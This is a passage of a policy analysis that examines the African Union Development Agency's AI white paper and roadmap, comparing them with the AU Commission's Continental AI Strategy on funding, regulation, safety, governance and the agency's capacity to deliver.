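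The proposed indicators include the number of countries with an AI strategy, research spending as a share of the economy, and AI's contribution to jobs and growth. The roadmap gives no starting values or targets for any of them. A country can add to the count of strategies just by publishing one, which can also improve its score on the Oxford Insights index. Economists find AI's contribution to jobs and growth very hard to measure, even in rich countries.

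The roadmap is unclear about where governments should send their national reports. In one chapter, they report to the secretariat for the second ten-year plan of Agenda 2063. In another, they send their data to an "AU AI Secretariat", which the roadmap does not mention anywhere else. AUDA-NEPAD would run both the programme and the dashboard, so it would be reporting on its own success. The advisory council could provide an independent check, but the roadmap does not explain who would appoint its members or whether they could publish criticism.

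### The money

Both versions of the roadmap replace the white paper's single AI fund with two. A grant fund would keep the original US$100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. A new investment fund would have US$200 million over five years to lend to AI companies or buy shares in them.

Together, the funds would spend US$60 million a year:

- US$14 million in grants for start-ups
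- US$6 million in grants for research
- US$40 million in loans and share purchases.

Divided equally among the 55 Member States, this is about US$1.1 million each per year, of which only US$109,000 is for research. By comparison, AUDA-NEPAD lists a French programme of €1.5 billion over five years, which is €300 million a year for one country. The white paper describes an innovation fund for Rwanda and its region that raised about US$100 million, as much as the grant fund would have for the whole continent. (The 2024 draft mentions a US$100 million "AI for Good Fund" in Rwanda, which is probably the same fund under a wrong name.)

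So the money could not pay for data centres or supercomputers, but it could help many very young companies. According to the white paper, the African incubator Villgro has supported more than 40 companies with about US$1.2 million in seed funding, about US$30,000 each. At that rate, US$14 million would support more than 450 start-ups a year. The investment fund would reach far fewer, because in the draft AUDA-NEPAD planned investments of US$500,000 to US$5 million. At that size, US$200 million would pay for 40 to 400 investments over the five years.

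An equal division is also unlikely. In the first quarter of 2025, over 83% of Africa's AI start-up funding went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, according to a commissioner quoted in an African Union press release. If the start-up money from both funds followed that pattern, the other 51 countries would share about US$9 million a year, or US$180,000 each. Neither version of the roadmap has a rule for sharing the money among countries. Without one, governments of poorer countries would have little reason to contribute.

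The 2025 roadmap also describes the investment fund in two different ways. In the annex, the fund lends money and buys shares, but in an earlier chapter it gives grants to researchers and innovation hubs. The fund could reuse money it gets back from successful investments, but not money it gives away as grants. AUDA-NEPAD would place it inside the existing African Education, Science, Technology and Innovation Fund and seek money from governments, development banks, donors and private investors, but does not suggest how much each should pay. According to the draft, the fund "currently stands at" US$100 million, although the same document proposes creating it.

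The white paper gives larger figures, but neither appears in the roadmap. It recommends that governments commit over US$500 million to AI research and business "under the Plan", without identifying the plan, and up to US$950 million for "superclusters", an idea it seems to have taken from Canada.

#### A prize modelled on DARPA

Both versions also propose an annual African Union AI Challenge, with prizes of US$100,000 to US$2 million for start-ups and universities that solve problems in fields such as health, farming and education. The challenge is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. AUDA-NEPAD does not say how many prizes there would be, so the annual cost is unknown.

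Prizes are attractive because the sponsor pays only for success. They work best when everyone can tell who has won, as in DARPA's Grand Challenge, where a driverless vehicle had to cross a desert course. A contest to detect malaria in blood samples with a set accuracy on a cheap phone could have a clear winner, but a contest to "improve healthcare" would not. Because prizes favour teams that can afford to work for months without pay, African start-ups would probably also need a small grant at the start.

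AUDA-NEPAD supports the idea of a prize by listing the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft as DARPA successes. These are poor evidence for a prize because all three came from years of direct government funding, and the military wanted to buy GPS and stealth aircraft.

### What a state with no AI law would have to do

Many African governments have recently written AI strategies. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) lists five countries that published one in 2024, including Ethiopia and Zambia, and five more that followed with plans or drafts in 2025. For the roadmap's first phase, a strategy is only the beginning. A country with no AI law would have to do roughly the following by the end of 2027:

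1. Write a national strategy, or revise the existing one to match the AU's.
2. Set up an AI council and decide what powers it has.
3. Amend the laws on data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property, and define the three risk tiers.
4. Create a system of certificates and audits, and train the regulators.
5. Open sandboxes in health, education, finance and farming, probably under four different regulators.
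6. Start AI courses at universities and technical colleges, and find people to teach them.
7. Run and evaluate pilots in farming, schools and health.
8. Offer tax breaks and grants to start-ups, and help pay for the AU fund.
9. Collect data on all of this and report it to the AU.

A government that started when AUDA-NEPAD finished the roadmap had less than three years to pass the laws, hire the staff and evaluate a school pilot. Starting in December 2026 leaves about a year, and even a rich country would struggle to do all this in that time.

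The roadmap also does not put these steps in order, although some depend on others. A health ministry that wants to test software for reading chest X-rays first needs a legal basis for using patients' images and a regulator who can supervise the trial. It then needs radiologists to check the software's results on local patients, and a rule for stopping the trial if the software misses too many cases. The ministry can judge whether to buy the software for every hospital only after these steps. A small country would do better to take one project through every stage than to open four sandboxes at once. It would learn which rules it needs, and it could share the results with its neighbours.

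### Too vague to check

The 2025 roadmap lists 20 actions for the first phase and 18 for the second. None of the 38 has a cost, a numerical target, its own deadline, or a named ministry or agency responsible for it. A typical action, "Launch AI regulatory sandboxes", has no specified number of sandboxes, companies or sectors, so it is unclear what a government would have to do to meet it.

Some vagueness is reasonable, because AUDA-NEPAD cannot set budgets for sovereign states, and Lesotho does not need the same programme as Nigeria. But the agency could have offered low, middle and high-cost versions of each step, with a model law and a standard pilot design. IDRC described the white paper and first roadmap as a template for national policies. Yet the roadmap has no application form for a sandbox, time limit, rules on compensation for people harmed in the trial, or estimate of the staff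 required, all of which a sandbox template would include.

AUDA-NEPAD could also have set targets for its own work, such as a date for the first readiness index or the number of countries it would help each year. The panel's 2021 report was easier to check because it included a few numerical targets.

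## What standing does this advice have, and what has come of it?

No African government has to follow the white paper or either version of the roadmap. AUDA-NEPAD can run programmes and give advice, but it cannot make law for Member States.

### Who can bind a government

States can bind themselves by ratifying an AU treaty. Under the AU's rules of procedure, the Assembly of heads of state and the Executive Council of ministers can also issue regulations and directives that states must apply. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions from these two bodies are only guidance.

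An agency white paper ranks below all of these. A minister can copy a paragraph from it into a bill, but that paragraph becomes binding only when the country's parliament passes the bill.

Making law by treaty is slow. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it entered into force in June 2023, according to the African Union. The single African AI law in the 2024 draft roadmap would probably need a similar treaty, which would bind only the countries that ratified it.

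The 2024 draft does not even commit the agency. In a notice near the front, AUDA-NEPAD describes the contents as work in progress and says the views are entirely the authors' and not necessarily its own or those of any AU state. The named authors are the panel and its secretariat, and five of the secretariat's eight members worked for AUDA-NEPAD. Such notices are normal in research papers, but this document has the agency's name in its title, so a minister could reasonably wonder whose advice it is. The 2025 edition has no such notice on its imprint page, which makes it a clearer statement of the agency's position but gives it no more legal force.

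APET's advice could gain stronger standing, because its reports can go to the summit of heads of state. On AI, however, the Executive Council endorsed the Commission's strategy.

### Two continental strategies

The overlap began with requests from two committees of ministers. The committee on education, science and technology made the request that led to APET. The committee on communications and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, in 2019 and asked for a working group on AI to study a common African position, a training framework for the continent, and a think tank to assess projects. The Commission's department of infrastructure and energy later led the strategy that resulted from this second request.

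For a time, APET and the Commission were each working on a continental strategy. In 2023 APET was still announcing that it was writing one. That November, the communications ministers approved a framework for the Commission's version. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy.

AUDA-NEPAD's draft roadmap is from the same month, and its subtitle reads "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". The agency had apparently accepted by then that the strategy itself would come from elsewhere. (The draft's list of abbreviations still shortens its title to "ACSA", which fits "AI Continental Strategy for Africa" much better than it fits a roadmap.)

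The Commission then held online consultations in April 2024 on the benefits and risks of AI, African capabilities and international cooperation. The Executive Council endorsed the finished strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

AUDA-NEPAD had experts on the Commission's task force, and the African Union thanks three of the agency's staff, Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam. But none of the three belonged to the panel's secretariat or to the white paper's group of 27 experts, and the acknowledgements don't name anyone from that group or the panel. Some may have contributed without being named, since the Commission also thanks unnamed experts from Member States. Still, the people who knew the agency's AI papers best seem to have had little part in the strategy that overtook those papers.

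In February 2025 AUDA-NEPAD recast its roadmap as a companion to the strategy, but the revision was incomplete. The imprint page still has the phrase "this Continental Strategy", and the suggested citation is the white paper's title with the word "Roadmap" in front. An official using this citation could easily confuse the roadmap, the white paper and the strategy.

### What the strategy took from the agency

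The strategy gives AUDA-NEPAD's papers little credit. It mentions the panel's 2021 report in a list of earlier African initiatives, alongside work by the African Development Bank and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The footnote cites a news item about the Kigali workshop instead of the report itself. The strategy does not cite the white paper or the draft roadmap.

The African Union probably also took its strategy's examples of AI in African healthcare from the 2021 report. The examples are systems that track cancer patients and systems that distribute medical supplies, and both types appear in the report.

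The strategy also repeats the 2021 report's growth projection and gives PwC's world figure correctly, but it adds a doubtful figure of its own. It says AI could add $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP", but elsewhere puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the gain about 44%.

The two bodies also agree on skills, data centres, start-ups and partnerships. This is weak evidence of influence, because almost every national AI strategy covers the same subjects.

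#### Regulation

The Commission starts from countries' existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights, competition and access to information. Governments would first enforce or amend these, then look for gaps. The strategy suggests that likely gaps include protection for gig workers, approval of AI as a medical device, and standards for AI that public bodies buy. The 2025 roadmap also recommends amending existing laws, but it treats gig-work platforms as a source of jobs and does not mention protecting the people who work on them.

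The larger difference is in what happens after something goes wrong. The Commission wants independent institutions that can enforce standards and give people a remedy. It also wants public registers that list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose which households receive cash payments, and it wrongly drops a family. Under the Commission's approach, the family could use a register to find out that the office uses such software and where to complain, and an independent institution could order the office to review the case. AUDA-NEPAD relies instead on audits, certificates and a national council, none of which gives the family a clear way to get its money back. The Commission's approach is better for citizens, though it would cost governments more. Like the roadmap, however, it recommends rules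 based on risk without defining the levels of risk.

The strategy also proposes a regional ethics board. Research groups that want to build new, large-scale AI systems would apply to it if their work could significantly affect African societies. The board could be useful for projects in Africa, but it could stop a project only if governments gave it that power. It would have even less control over a company that trains its models in California and sells access in Nairobi.

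#### Safety

The white paper calls the idea of AI dominating humans a myth, and the 2025 roadmap mentions AI safety mainly as a topic an advisory council would give guidance on. The African Union gives AI safety its own section, which covers fraud, impersonation, child abuse images, fake media that undermine elections, and generative AI in weapons and critical infrastructure.

One of its examples is a military system that wrongly predicts a conflict. In response, a government puts its forces on alert, its neighbour sees this and does the same, and each takes the other's reaction as proof of a threat. To study such dangers, the Commission proposes an expert group on peace and security, a centre for AI safety and an annual conference. It also wants to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "existential risks of AI".

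This is a real advance on the agency's papers, but the strategy defines a safe and secure system mainly as one that keeps intruders out and does not leak data. A medical chatbot could meet that definition and still recommend a fatal dose. The definition also omits the possibility of an AI system acting against its operators' wishes without any intruder, which is central to concerns about existential risk.

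### Who is in charge

AUDA-NEPAD gives itself the lead in its roadmap, including in raising money, but the strategy gives the Commission the job of writing a five-year implementation plan, raising money and coordinating Africa's position in international talks. The strategy's chapter on implementation does not name AUDA-NEPAD. It refers to the AU's "implementing agencies" as a group, and says they will need training in AI before they can do their part.

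The two texts are compatible if the Commission sets policy and AUDA-NEPAD runs the projects, which would suit a development agency. But both bodies have fundraising among their tasks, so a donor who wanted to fund African AI could approach either one, and each could claim to be the right one.

The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) describes a policy dialogue that its Commission held in Addis Ababa that May with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation. Participants from over 40 African countries attended, and the closing communiqué committed them to develop infrastructure, data, skills and research together. The Commission planned to hold the next dialogue at the AU summit in February 2026.

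The press release describes the event as building on the Continental AI Strategy. It does not mention AUDA-NEPAD or the roadmap, which was then three months old. A single press release is weak evidence, but a meeting about putting the strategy into practice was an obvious place to promote the roadmap as its practical companion.

### The same tools, planned twice

Most of the agency's main proposals have a close counterpart in the strategy. The funds, index, dashboard and council were still plans when AUDA-NEPAD finished the roadmap in February 2025.

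| Proposal | AUDA-NEPAD's plan | Counterpart in the Continental AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | US$100 million for grants and US$200 million for investment | A regional fund for responsible AI, with no amount |
| Research institute | In the white paper and the 2024 draft, dropped in 2025 | Centres of excellence for subjects such as farming, health, education and AI safety |
| Readiness index | An index still "to be developed" | An African AI readiness index |
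| Dashboard | A site run by AUDA-NEPAD with the Commission and regional blocs | An AU web platform with a dashboard |
| Advisory council | A council, with no start date | An advisory board, due in 2025 or 2026 |

The research institute was the easiest to give up. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa had already helped set up an African Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence in the Republic of Congo in 2022, and giving extra work to existing centres is cheaper than building a new one.

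AUDA-NEPAD may intend the index and the dashboard to be the tools that the Commission asked for. That would be sensible, but the roadmap does not make it clear. If the two bodies go ahead separately, a Zambian ministry will have to complete two AU surveys as well as UNESCO's readiness assessment, and the country could rank differently in each. The AU would also have an advisory council and an advisory board on AI, in addition to APET.

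The strategy's advisory board is due by the end of 2026, but the roadmap's deadline for launching the investment fund is the end of 2027, so the fund is not yet late.

#### Influence on national policy

The agency's advice came too late to have much influence on the first African AI strategies. In July 2024 the African Union counted six countries with a separate AI strategy: Mauritius, which published its first in 2018; Algeria and Egypt, from 2021; and Benin, Rwanda and Senegal, from 2023. All six strategies came out before AUDA-NEPAD circulated the white paper. The panel's 2021 report could have influenced the last three, but the agency says it came out only in February 2023.

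Governments that wrote strategies later could have used the agency's papers, but they could also have used the Continental AI Strategy, UNESCO's guidance, Smart Africa's blueprint or advisers from a German aid programme called FAIR Forward. All of these recommend training and better data, so finding the same recommendations in a national strategy is not evidence of AUDA-NEPAD's influence. Better evidence would be a citation of the agency's papers or a distinctive detail from them, such as splitting a fund 70 to 30 between start-ups and research.

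The panel aimed for at least 30 African countries to have AI policies within five years, which means by August 2026. The magazine African Business lists ten strategies, plans and drafts for 2024 and 2025. Together with the Commission's six, that makes about 16, roughly half the target, although the magazine's list may be incomplete and does not cover 2026.

### A white paper on jobs

AUDA-NEPAD also adopted a white paper on AI and the future of work on 4 June 2024, six weeks before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted White Paper for AI*, the white paper covers how generative AI could raise productivity and change jobs, but also disrupt work, widen inequality and make Africa more dependent on foreign technology. The agency's proposed responses include AI education, digital infrastructure, local innovation,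 fair labour practices and African control over data.

Companies can ignore the paper without breaking any rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, files it under "design and testing standards", a label that makes it look more like regulation than it is. The word "adopted" here means only that the agency approved its own document.

The paper addressed a weakness in the agency's earlier work, which was inconsistent about whether AI would destroy jobs. But it seems to have had little effect on the agency's plans. Eight months later, the 2025 roadmap dropped income support for displaced workers. The roadmap does suggest working with the International Labour Organization to measure how many jobs AI creates, but a study that also counted the jobs lost would be more useful.

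### Coherence or more confusion?

In March 2024, when the white paper was beginning to circulate, Fokane described African responses to AI as "disparate" and expected the paper to make policy more coherent.

CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, was less hopeful in a later assessment. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* argues that the AU now has too many AI documents, including the white paper and the roadmap. It credits the roadmap with adding specific actions to the white paper's broad goals, but warns that governments will pick different priorities from the various texts, and that some may give up on them and copy European rules.

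AUDA-NEPAD's best reply is that the strategy sets policy and the roadmap explains how to carry it out. Some variety is also healthy, and CIPIT itself wants each country to adapt the strategy to its own needs. A country that depends on farming should not have the same priorities as one with a large banking sector. The problem is greater where countries need a common approach, as with levels of risk. The agency's reply also does not explain why the AU needs two indexes.

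CIPIT also criticises the Commission for not adequately considering the most vulnerable users, and wants people with disabilities, women and rural Africans to have a say in how governments carry out the strategy. The same criticism applies to the roadmap. AUDA-NEPAD includes farmers, students and social media influencers among the people to involve, but not people with disabilities, who would be among the first to suffer if a biometric identity system could not read their fingerprints or faces.

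CIPIT's own analysis has a gap on rights. It says predictive software can make societies safer by helping police decide where to send officers, but it does not mention the bias in police records.

#### Dependence on donors

Foreign money is another concern. CIPIT argues that donors and technology companies can end up setting the African agenda, and that Africans often have only a token role in global talks. AUDA-NEPAD's AI work fits part of this description, since Canada's IDRC paid for much of it. The Commission also relied on UNESCO for technical support with the strategy, which recommends several UNESCO tools.

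The strategy calls for African governments and companies to be the main investors in African AI. That is a reasonable aim, but the strategy also reports that Africa's private sector invests very little in AI. Until that changes, refusing foreign money would mostly mean doing less. Publishing who paid for each document and what they asked for in return would be a more practical safeguard.

#### Can the agency deliver?

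In *From vision to delivery*, a September 2026 partner article in New African, AUDA-NEPAD claims that its programme portfolio grew from about US$30 million to more than US$300 million in four years, and that it ran programmes in every AU state during the past year. It also reports that 14 governments have asked it to open national offices. Its chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, wants the portfolio to reach US$1 billion by 2029.

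These are the agency's own figures, in an article that promotes its work. They cover all its programmes and do not show how much went to AI or which governments received help with an AI law. A portfolio can also include money promised for future years, so it does not measure what the agency has spent. The requests for offices are a better sign that governments value its help, though they do not show what that help achieved.

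The roadmap is ambitious. Its two AI funds would need US$300 million between them, about as much as AUDA-NEPAD says it now manages for all purposes.
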